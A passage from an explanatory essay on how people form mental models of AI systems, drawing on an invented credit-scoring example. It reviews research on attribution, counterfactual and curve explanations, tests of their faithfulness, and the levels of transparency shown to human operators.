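Her belief that the system chose "wolf" rises from 0.20 to 0.27 ÷ (0.22 + 0.27) = 0.55. She still sees a husky, but she now thinks the system probably got it wrong. If the map had highlighted only the animal, her belief that the system chose "husky" would have risen from 0.80 to 0.90.

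To test the theory, the researchers measured its parts on separate groups. To measure the priors, they had 41 people guess which of two labels a classifier had given each of 89 photos, without seeing a map. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the areas they thought mattered for each label. Another 46 people made the same guesses as the first group, but with the system's maps.

The researchers had picked so many difficult photos that the classifier was right on only 30 of the 89. Without maps, people still expected it to give the correct label 73 percent of the time. When the classifier was wrong, people correctly predicted its answer 33 percent of the time without a map and 47 percent with one. When it was right, the maps slightly reduced their success, from 86 to 83 percent. People did worse with the map than without it on 33 of the photos.

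The theory reproduced this pattern. Across photos, its predictions of how often people would guess the classifier's answer had a high rank correlation (0.86) with how often they did. However, the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and some of the success comes from the priors, which they had measured directly. Better evidence for the comparison of explanations comes from a preregistered test, in which the full formula beat the priors alone by a modest but statistically significant margin. The formula predicts only a group's average, and it requires other people to have first drawn their own explanations for the same photos. Yang and colleagues leave extending it to text and tables, and so to anything like the credit display, for later research.

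A reader's first view also matters in tasks with text. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI's confidence was high or the person's own was low. People whose first view was wrong were more likely to correct it if they saw an explanation, even when the AI was wrong too. Genc and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a weak argument for an answer you share can make you doubt it.

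### First impressions that persist

A user's beliefs about a system should become more accurate with experience, but giving too much weight to early examples can hinder this. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people use a tool that recognises activities in cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of policies. Everyone checked the same policies, but some people began with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly.

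People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first. The second group made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the tool. Yet the first group had the more accurate picture of what the tool could do, so people can apparently know a system's strengths without knowing when to stop trusting it.

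An earlier study by the same group, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), found that first impressions mattered most to people who knew the subject. Their trust was significantly lower after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted theirs as they saw more of the system. If that holds for lending, an experienced loan officer who sees two absurd scores in the first week may dismiss the system.

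Larger experiments have since found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photos, each with a box supposedly marking where an AI had found a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first of two experiments, the boxes were right 60 percent of the time in every group. In one group, accuracy rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second. In another it fell from 80 to 40, and in a third it stayed level. The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the AI. It made little consistent difference to the quality of their corrections and none to how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was. In the second experiment, people did two sessions and believed that an update had taken place in between. The order then had no effect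 on agreement either.

The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who can make out a face can judge each box separately, whatever came before. Searching through videos leaves more room for a general opinion of the tool to affect judgment. A loan officer can't see at a glance whether a score is right and may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays, so the warning from Nourani and colleagues seems more relevant to lending. It is also easy to act on, because training can include both cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong from the first day.

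### Feeling that one understands

People also tend to overrate how well they understand complex systems, a tendency Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of a system, then explained it in detail, answered questions about it and read an expert's account. Having to explain the system lowered their ratings.

*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) describes how Chromik and his colleagues adapted this procedure to a system that predicts the risk of loan default. The display used feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output, much like the three bars in the invented example. Forty people took part in supervised video sessions, and 107 did the study online on their own. After exploring the display, they wrote down how they thought the system worked,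 predicted its output in eight cases, and then saw the correct answers. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

The average rating fell from 4.60 after exploring to 3.73 by the end in the supervised group, and from 4.75 to 3.64 in the online group. On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing an explanation led 48 percent of the supervised group to lower their rating, but only 25 percent of the online group. The online group had spent less than half as long exploring and were more confident in their predictions.

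Part of the final drop is to be expected, since people had just seen a bad mark. The steadiness of the average ratings while people were making the predictions is more revealing. People were using their mental models and mostly failing, but they didn't notice.

Six people thought aloud as they explored, and their comments show where their mental models went wrong. They focused on striking cases, made rules from two or three features, and sometimes assumed that raising a feature's value always moves the risk in the same direction. When a case broke that assumption, some judged the system illogical. Each attribution described only one case, so these readers were concluding more than the explanation supported. The invented credit system only adds and subtracts, so its bars would mislead fewer people in this way.

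### Explanations with nothing in them

The lender could also write: "Our system calculated your score by analysing your data." This has the form of a reason but gives the applicant nothing she could use to predict or dispute the score. Eiband and colleagues found that such explanations, which researchers call *placebic*, can still raise people's trust in a system.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, offers a likely reason. People often think quickly and take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is capable, without examining how the system behaves. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent such mistakes, since in one surveyed study both AI experts and novices placed unwarranted faith in numbers. In fuzzy-trace terms, a hurried reader may take away only the gist that a reason was given.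 Chromik warns that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive people.

The radiology experiment shows that explanations can also help people correct their mistakes, so readers don't always ignore the content. But higher trust is not evidence that they used the content. A lender could test this by comparing its real letter with one of the same length that explains nothing. If applicants trust both letters equally and answer questions about their score no better after reading the real one, the real explanation only reassures them.

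### Mental models of language models

Most of these experiments involved a system with one narrow task. A language model will respond to almost any request, so its users have far more behaviour to predict. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review of research on decisions people make with help from language models, distinguishes between maintaining a mental model and building one. People maintain a model when new information fits what they already believe. They build or restructure one when they meet something new or contradictory. Novices tend to rely too much on a system because they lack the knowledge to spot its errors, so they also miss the contradictions that would make them rebuild their mental model.

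The review suggests that well-crafted explanations can reinforce users' existing mental models and keep them in line with how the system decides. Reinforcing a mental model is good only if it is roughly right. If the theory of Yang and colleagues extends to text, language models carry a particular risk, because they can produce just the explanation the user would have written, and a close match strengthens the user's belief that the system reached the answer they expected. Users may also take a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. As the review suggests, more use should help people understand better what a language model can and can't do, but probably only in areas where they can recognise a bad answer.

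### Finding out what readers believe

A designer can learn a good deal about readers' beliefs before designing the display, most simply by asking for predictions. In the credit example, the designer could show people a few invented files without scores and ask which applicants the lender would approve. Their answers are their priors, as in the group that saw no maps. The designer could then ask which entries should count against each applicant, and how heavily, which is equivalent to asking people to outline areas on a photo. Readers need the most explanation where their answers differ from what the system does.

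Predictions show what people believe but not why. Having people think aloud and questioning them afterwards, as Norman did, can reveal some of their reasons. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, also lists structured interviews and questions asked while people are doing another task. Norman found that people are more confident in some parts of their mental models than in others, so it helps to ask how sure they are. An applicant who is certain that everyone starts at 100 will probably need a direct correction ("everyone starts at 50"), while one who has never thought about it may only need to see the number.

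People's actions can be as informative as what they tell an interviewer. Kieras and Bovair asked people to work out the procedures for operating the panel themselves. Among those who knew how the panel worked, 89 percent of button presses made sense given its mechanism, compared with 50 percent among the others. A prototype that lets applicants change entries and watch the score would produce similar evidence. For example, someone who starts by changing her address believes that the lender scores people by where they live.

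Chromik's writing task is also useful. People rate their understanding, describe in 50 to 100 words how they think the system works, and then rate themselves again. A lower second rating suggests that they found a gap in their understanding that they hadn't noticed before. The designer should do all this before showing any explanation, because an explanation changes the beliefs being studied. The designer should also vary the order of the cases, to avoid mistaking a first impression for a belief people already held.

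Norman warns that researchers have only their own model of the user's mental model, never the mental model itself. A designer's notes on what applicants believe are one such model and need to be tested on new people.

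## Choosing an explanation and stating its limits

The applicant wants to know what cost her the most points and what would get her approved. No common type of explanation reliably answers both questions. Each type has a *scope*, the set of questions it can answer correctly, and a designer can choose between types by comparing their scopes with each reader's list of questions. Three types together answer most of a refused applicant's questions about her own case: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a curve showing how her score would change as one entry in her file changes.

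### Feature attribution

The three bars in the invented example are a feature attribution. Many attribution tools, including the widely used SHAP, give the inputs shares that add up to the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the score of applicant x, φ₀ is a baseline, and φᵢ is the share of input i. For the invented applicant, the sum is:

38 = 50 + (−14) + (−6) + 8

The bars show which entry counted most towards her score, and whether each entry raised or lowered it.

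Checking that the shares add up can reveal that something is wrong or missing, as the 50 was, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the shares are right. Shares of −10, −8 and +6 would also bring 50 down to 38, and they would misrepresent the system. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that any method built to make the shares add up passes this check trivially.

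The shares also depend on the baseline. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used SHAP to explain credit scores by comparing each applicant with an average one. The invented lender instead compares its applicant with an empty file. Suppose the average applicant loses 5 points for missed payments and 3 for card use, and gains 4 for credit history. The baseline is then 50 − 5 − 3 + 4 = 46, and the applicant's shares are −9, −3 and +4, which added to 46 again give 38.

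Both sets of bars are correct, but the second could keep her from getting the loan. If she reads −3 as meaning that paying down her card would add three points, she will expect to score 41, one short of the pass mark, and may not pay it down. In fact, she would score 44. An attribution divides the difference between the present score and a baseline among the entries. Each share equals the effect of changing that entry only in simple cases, like the lender's original bars.

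### Counterfactual explanation

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the sentence telling the applicant that she would have scored 44 with lower card use shows her what she could do.

The counterfactual does not show what mattered most. Missed payments took more than twice as many points off her score as card use did, but the sentence mentions only card use, because that was the smaller of the changes that would have been enough. It also doesn't show that the lender had a choice and could truthfully have named the missed payments instead. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi point out that counterfactuals depend on decisions about which inputs people can change and how the inputs relate to each other. A tool that ignores which inputs people can change may tell her that she should have opened her first account ten years earlier.

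A counterfactual also describes the current system and assumes the rest of her file stays the same. If the lender retrains the system before she reapplies in the spring, the counterfactual may no longer be true.

### The curve for one input

A tool draws the curve, called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, by holding the rest of the applicant's file fixed, varying one entry across its range, and plotting the score at each value. Suppose the invented lender deducts the six points from anyone who uses more than half of their card limit. The applicant's curve for card use then stays at 44 up to half the limit, drops to 38, and stays there. She can work out from this how far she has to pay the card down. She can also see that going from 90 to 60 percent of her limit would not raise her score, which neither the bars nor the counterfactual sentence showed.

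A steep curve is easy to mistake for a sign of importance. If a different lender's scores fall sharply after a fourth late payment, the curve for someone who has never paid late will still show that drop, even though it has not lowered her score.

The curve also describes only one applicant. In the invented system, everyone's curve for card use has the same shape because the points for one entry never depend on another. In a neural network, the effect of one entry can depend on another, so card use might count heavily against people with a short credit history and hardly at all against others. One applicant's curve would then be a poor guide to someone else's. For the same reason, it isn't always safe to add the gains from two curves.

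### Comparing the scopes

The table follows the scopes that Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi set out, with wording from the credit example. It applies to systems in general, but the invented system in that example is so simple that some readings outside these scopes would happen to be right.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entry counted most towards my score? | Yes | No | No |
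| Did my card use raise or lower my score? | Yes | No | No |
| What would happen to my score if only my card use fell? | No | Only for the change it describes | Yes |
| What could I change to be approved? | No | Yes | Yes, if one change is enough |
| Does the system treat other applicants the same way? | No | No | No |

The applicant therefore needs at least two of these. The loan officer has some questions that none of the three can answer. To learn how often people with this score repay, or for which applicants the system tends to be wrong, the officer needs records of past performance. To answer the question about a disputed missed payment, the officer could delete the payment and run the score again.

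### Checking faithfulness before display

An explanation has to be faithful before its scope matters. The invented lender can read the correct points straight off its own system. With a neural network, nobody has a correct attribution to compare against, so all the checks are indirect. (A language model's reasoning trace needs different checks again.)

An explanation that looks sensible is not necessarily one to accept. A loan officer who agrees with the bars has confirmed only that they match the officer's own views. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) makes the same point about brain scans. Closer overlap between a saliency map and a tumour does not by itself establish that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

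#### Remove or change inputs

The most direct check is to change an input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The false shares of −10, −8 and +6 imply that deleting the missed payments would raise the score by 10, to 48. The system returns 52, which reveals an error that adding up the shares could not.

When a model has many inputs, researchers usually remove them in the order of importance the explanation gives them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common measures of how far the prediction drops, one after removing the top-ranked inputs and the other after keeping only those inputs. For images, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation method by removing parts of the picture in order of importance, restoring them in the same order, and plotting the model's output after each step. The score is the area under the restoring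 curve minus the area under the removing curve. A high score means that the output drops sharply soon after the supposedly important parts are removed and recovers soon after they are restored.

The weakness is that the tester has to replace whatever they remove with another value. An applicant can have no missed payments, but every applicant has an age. The tester could substitute the average age, a random age or zero, and each might give a different result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value, and describes these measures as unreliable in their current state. Some replacements also create cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history, and the system's response to such a case may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. For this reason, Akter et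 al. treat the scores as complementary evidence.

Even with good replacements, entries that matter can seem unimportant because their effects nearly cancel out. If the tester keeps only the applicant's missed payments, her score is 36, close to the original 38, even though the other two entries contribute −6 and +8.

Testing an explanation by removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs act together. Suppose another lender deducts 20 points only when missed payments and high card use occur in the same file. SHAP averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, so it gives each of them −10. Removing either one restores all 20 points, so a tester who removes inputs one at a time would report an error, although −10 each is a reasonable way to divide the deduction. Removing inputs in combination as well as singly helps.

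#### Randomise the model

An explanation of a system should change if the system does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this principle in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

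If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one common explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. In the credit example, the lender would replace −14, −6 and +8 with random numbers and run the explanation tool again. If the bars still showed missed payments as the main problem, the tool would reflect something other than the system, perhaps a general assumption about credit.

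Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, whose maps did not change however badly the researchers damaged the network. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without a trained model. Other methods were harder to judge by eye. With two of them, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, though the pattern of positive and negative values had stopped resembling the original almost at once.

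Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A tool that reversed the sign of every share would pass, because its bars would change whenever the system did. Failing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. Guided Backpropagation passed when the study used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. An explanation that outlines everything in a picture may look the same before and after randomisation simply because the picture contains only one object. Researchers still use randomisation as a routine check. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does so, though on 100 images rather than its full 1,000 because of the computation required.

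#### Compare methods that disagree

A team can also run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial in one and counted against it in the other. Interviewees mostly ignored differences in the exact numbers, which methods calculate on different scales. They worried when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

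The researchers developed measures based on these concerns. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the proportion of the top k inputs that two explanations share. In the credit example, the two largest true shares belong to missed payments and credit history, while the two largest false ones (−10 and −8) belong to missed payments and card use. Only missed payments is in both pairs, so feature agreement is 0.5. When the researchers applied six methods to real datasets, disagreement was generally stronger on German loan applications, with 20 inputs, than on records of criminal defendants, with seven. It also tended to increase with model complexity.

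Disagreement between methods is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which method is right. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A better start is to check whether the methods address the same question. The lender's two sets of bars are both correct and differ only in the baseline they compare the applicant with, which is 50 in one and 46 in the other. If the baselines match and the signs still conflict, the team can change the inputs again and see which explanation predicts the result.

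Agreement between explanation methods can mislead too, since methods that share an assumption can share its errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust how much the explanations disagree when they train a model. A lender could therefore train a model so that its explanations match, and the match would be poor evidence that either explanation is faithful.

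These checks catch different errors, but no combination of them amounts to proof. The lender should run them on a varied sample of past applications, especially those near the pass mark, where a small error in the explanation can lead someone to the wrong decision. It should also record the baseline and replacement values, because nobody can interpret the results without them.

### How people misread a faithful explanation

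Suppose the bars pass every check. Readers may still misuse them, and technical training is only a partial protection.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. Each used either SHAP or a tool that displays a model built from separate, additive effects. The researchers had planted problems in the data or the task, based on ones practitioners had described to them. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, which put a spike in the chart at that age.

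The 11 participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed anything odd about age. One saw a spike in a chart, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience had a similar result. Only 5.6 percent accurately described what the scores on a chart for a single prediction represented, and another 16.4 percent were partly right. More than half showed no understanding of the scores, often mistaking them for the model's predictions, which would be like reading the −14 in the credit example as the applicant's result. The 5.6 percent figure is probably a little low, because the researchers did not count people who merely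 repeated the axis title, some of whom may have known more than they wrote. The researchers also found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper one.

About half of the survey group saw scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

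The data scientists' mistakes mostly concerned what was on the charts. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied what people infer beyond what an explanation shows. They gave 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of systems that predict the risk of a disease. The systems were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation showed, and the second was about something relevant that it left out, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

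For example, one chart ranked the inputs by their overall importance to the system but did not show whether each raised or lowered the risk. Many people still inferred a direction from it. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% |
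| Chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

People who did well on what the explanations showed were no better than others at spotting what the explanations left out. For the importance chart and the model's structure, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. People recognised the limits of the counterfactual, one of the two harder explanations, most often (39 percent of the time). But the model's full structure was the hardest to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy charts. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been trickier. It is safer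 to conclude that people read too much into all four explanations, and that a lender can't detect this by asking only about what its display shows.

### Stating the limits and adding a second explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi looked for a remedy in a setting very close to the invented example. They trained a neural network on real credit data to score applicants for a higher card limit, with 50 as the pass mark. They then interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning.

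Each person studied an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves for an applicant who had scored 31. After each one they answered four questions using only that explanation: which inputs mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. They generally read the displayed information correctly. When it wasn't there, they rarely noticed, and worked out an answer from assumptions of their own:

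- With the attribution, four of the nine assumed that the bars showed how the score would respond to a change. One reasoned that inputs with negative bars must have low values, so the applicant should increase them. By that logic, the applicant in the invented example should run up her card.
- With the counterfactual, seven assumed that the inputs it mentioned were the most important ones. They would have concluded that card use was her main problem.
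- With the curves, all nine judged importance from the steepness or shape, and all nine assumed that the same trends would hold for other applicants.

The researchers call such explanations *leaky*. A chart hides the details of how a tool produced it, which is a problem only when someone asks a question whose answer depends on those details.

Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though the set contained the answer to every question. People tended to pick a favourite and either ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already thought. One participant dismissed the attribution because its increases and decreases made no sense to them, and relied on the curves for everything. A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation did little better. It gave people the correct information, but they did not learn why their earlier reasoning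 had been wrong.

So the researchers built a chatbot that also corrects the user's reasoning. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on screen answers that. If it doesn't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that does. For example, if a user looking at a curve asks which input matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve shows the effect of varying one input at a time and so can't be used to rank them. It then shows an attribution. The design draws on research into *refutation texts*, which correct a misconception by stating it, explaining why it is wrong and giving the right answer.

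#### The experiment

The researchers tested this online with 316 people in six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw attributions and three saw curves. Within each set of three, one group had only the explanation and a brief note about it, one also had a chatbot that stated the limits, and one had the full chatbot, which stated the limits and added a second explanation. Everyone studied two sample applicants and then, with the chatbots removed, answered five questions about each of two new applicants. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten.

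| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated, second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attribution, four answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

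On the answerable questions about curves, the group with the full chatbot scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the group with no chatbot.

Someone who knew nothing and always chose "cannot tell" would score 60 percent in total, well above both groups that saw attributions or curves alone. Two of the attribution totals also don't match the scores they combine. Four questions at 67.6 percent and six at 28.7 percent average 44.3 percent, not 49.3, and the total in the last column should be 71.6 percent, not 76.0. The gain is about 27 points with either set of totals.

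With the attribution, people did better on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. If the chatbots had merely made them cautious, they would have chosen "cannot tell" too often and done worse on the answerable ones. The second explanation helped mostly on the unanswerable questions, which suggests that people recognise the limits of one explanation more easily once they have seen what a different one is for.

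However, some of the "wrong" answers about curves are arguable. The researchers held that people couldn't tell from the curves which inputs had the biggest impact on the score. But a person who took "impact" to mean how much the score would change if the input changed could reasonably have answered from the curves.

#### How far to trust the result

The comparison with no chatbot probably overstates how much the chatbots helped. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant (six, according to the on-screen instructions). The instructions also told them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions that hinted at its limits. These groups spent about 16 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10 for the others. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and from practice at what the quiz tested.

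The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups had the same instructions and took nearly the same time. Adding the second explanation raised total accuracy by 14.5 points for attributions and 22.7 for curves. But no group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that a second explanation isn't enough by itself comes from the nine interviews.

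The quiz also came almost immediately, after only two sample applicants. A loan officer might have forgotten the lesson a month later, or learned it from experience without a chatbot. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the unanswerable questions about attributions and two-fifths of those about curves.

People's ratings of the explanations would have been a poor guide to how well they understood them. Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the groups. Among people shown the attribution, those who learned only its limits understood it better than the group with no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A lender that judged its display by such ratings might remove the sentence about limits that was helping people understand.

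### Putting the limits in the letter

The applicant has a letter rather than a chatbot, so the lender has to guess which wrong conclusions she is likely to draw, and it can't list them all. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi advise against setting out every limit in advance, because readers would then have to work out which ones matter to them. The lender can instead look at how people misread its rough draft and correct the misreadings that would lead to a bad decision.

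Suppose that several people thought each repayment on the card would win back a few points. The letter could read:

"Everyone starts with 50 points. Missed payments took off 14, high card use took off 6, and your long credit history added 8, so your score is 38. We approve applicants at 42. You will get the 6 points back all at once when you use half of your card limit or less, not gradually as you pay off your card. If nothing else changes, your score will then be 44."

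The fourth sentence states a limit of the bars, and the last gives the answer they lack. This adapts the experiment's method, which was tested on replies to people's own questions, so the lender would still have to find out whether it works in print.

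## How much to show, and when

The applicant in the invented credit example can study a five-sentence letter for days. The loan officer has a few minutes for each case, and someone supervising a team of drones may have seconds. Every line on a screen takes time to read, and some lines make people's decisions worse.

### Three levels of information about an agent

Much of the evidence on amount comes from military research on *agents*, meaning software or robots that pursue a goal with some independence. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an operator needs to know about one. It has three levels, which follow the levels of situation awareness:

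- *Level 1*: what the agent is doing, what its goal is, and what it proposes to do next.
- *Level 2*: the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent took into account.
- *Level 3*: what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

In the credit example, the recommendation to refuse is at level 1 and the three bars are at level 2. A forecast of whether the applicant would repay, with a warning that her file is incomplete, would be at level 3.

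Each level of a person's situation awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels of information as separate, so a designer can leave one out. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, without the reasons. This idea is useful for a designer with little space, but nobody had tested it, according to Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*.

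A good display should lead operators to accept more of an agent's right advice and override more of its wrong advice. The purpose of the model is not to increase trust in the agent. If the agent is unreliable, Chen and colleagues expect a more transparent display to lower trust in it.

They also expected that giving operators more to read would increase their workload. The system can reduce that workload by handling some of the mental steps. In the credit example, showing "4 points short" means the officer doesn't have to remember the pass mark and subtract.

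### What reasons and uncertainty add

The best-known test of the model is the drone experiment mentioned earlier, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). People directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. In three missions out of eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of something the agent didn't know, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

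Everyone did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning about things like speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The third also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Accepted the recommended plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
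| Reasoning added | 87% | 67% |
| Reasoning and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% |

Accounts of this experiment usually give only the gains, which were 11 and 12 "percent" for reasoning and a further 2 and 14 for uncertainty. These figures are percentage points. Bhaskara gives the rates in the last two rows, where the rise from 67 to 81 percent is 14 points, or about 21 percent of 67. The rates in the first row were calculated by subtracting 11 and 12 points from those in the second.

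People who saw only the plans did little better than chance at rejecting bad recommendations. Showing the agent's reasoning helped them both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Showing its uncertainty made almost no difference when the agent was right but helped a lot when it was wrong, presumably because it gave people a reason to check the plan against what they knew.

How much showing uncertainty helps depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment, where the system was wrong three times in eight, adding uncertainty raised the share of correct decisions from about 80 to 86 percent. If people reacted the same way to a system that was wrong only once in twenty, the share would rise from 86.0 to 88.6 percent. But they might not, since people who rarely see a system fail tend to stop checking it.

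Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research based on the model, describes a replication with a slightly different screen. People again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond. The review also cites a study in which information about the accuracy of sensors helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. Until a test shows otherwise, a designer should therefore assume that extra information slows people down.

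Information about uncertainty did not help in every task. In another experiment in the same review, people watched a display from a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and were periodically tested on what they knew about the robot. They understood its reasons and predicted its future state slightly better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasoning. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

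The tasks probably explain the difference. The drone operators had to accept or reject a plan, and they had outside information that could show it was wrong. People watching the supply robot had no such choice, so they could do little with a statement of doubt. A loan officer who can phone an applicant or ask for another document is in the drone operators' position, while one who cannot override the score is closer to the people watching the robot.

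### Transparency in the control room

Most of these experiments used simplified simulations, often with students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices attached to particular parts of the plant. These devices included controllers, which regulate things like temperature and pressure, and interlocks, which block certain operator actions when they would be unsafe. Showing this activity improved the crews' performance. The benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation took over whole operating procedures and had its own displays.

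One possible reason is that information about a single device answers a question the operator already has. If a valve won't open, for instance, it helps to see that an interlock is holding it shut. But to follow automation that runs the whole plant, the operator has to keep track of its work as well as their own.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 experiment from the same research, probably the third experiment, as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes how the automation in the 2009 study took the plant from a cold start to half power while the operators stood by for failures. The operators weren't used to automation with that much control. The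 study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, so the transparent displays may not have been the only source of trouble.

Hiding the automation can be far worse. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The designers assumed the software would work reliably in the background. It had no display of its own, and at first neither the pilots' manual nor their training for the new model mentioned it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against it. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots what the software did only after the first crash.

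Yet, as Skraaning and colleagues note, electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers don't have to supervise it or take over from it, whereas the pilots had to take over when the software failed. If a person may have to step in, the display should at least show that the automation is acting and how to stop it.

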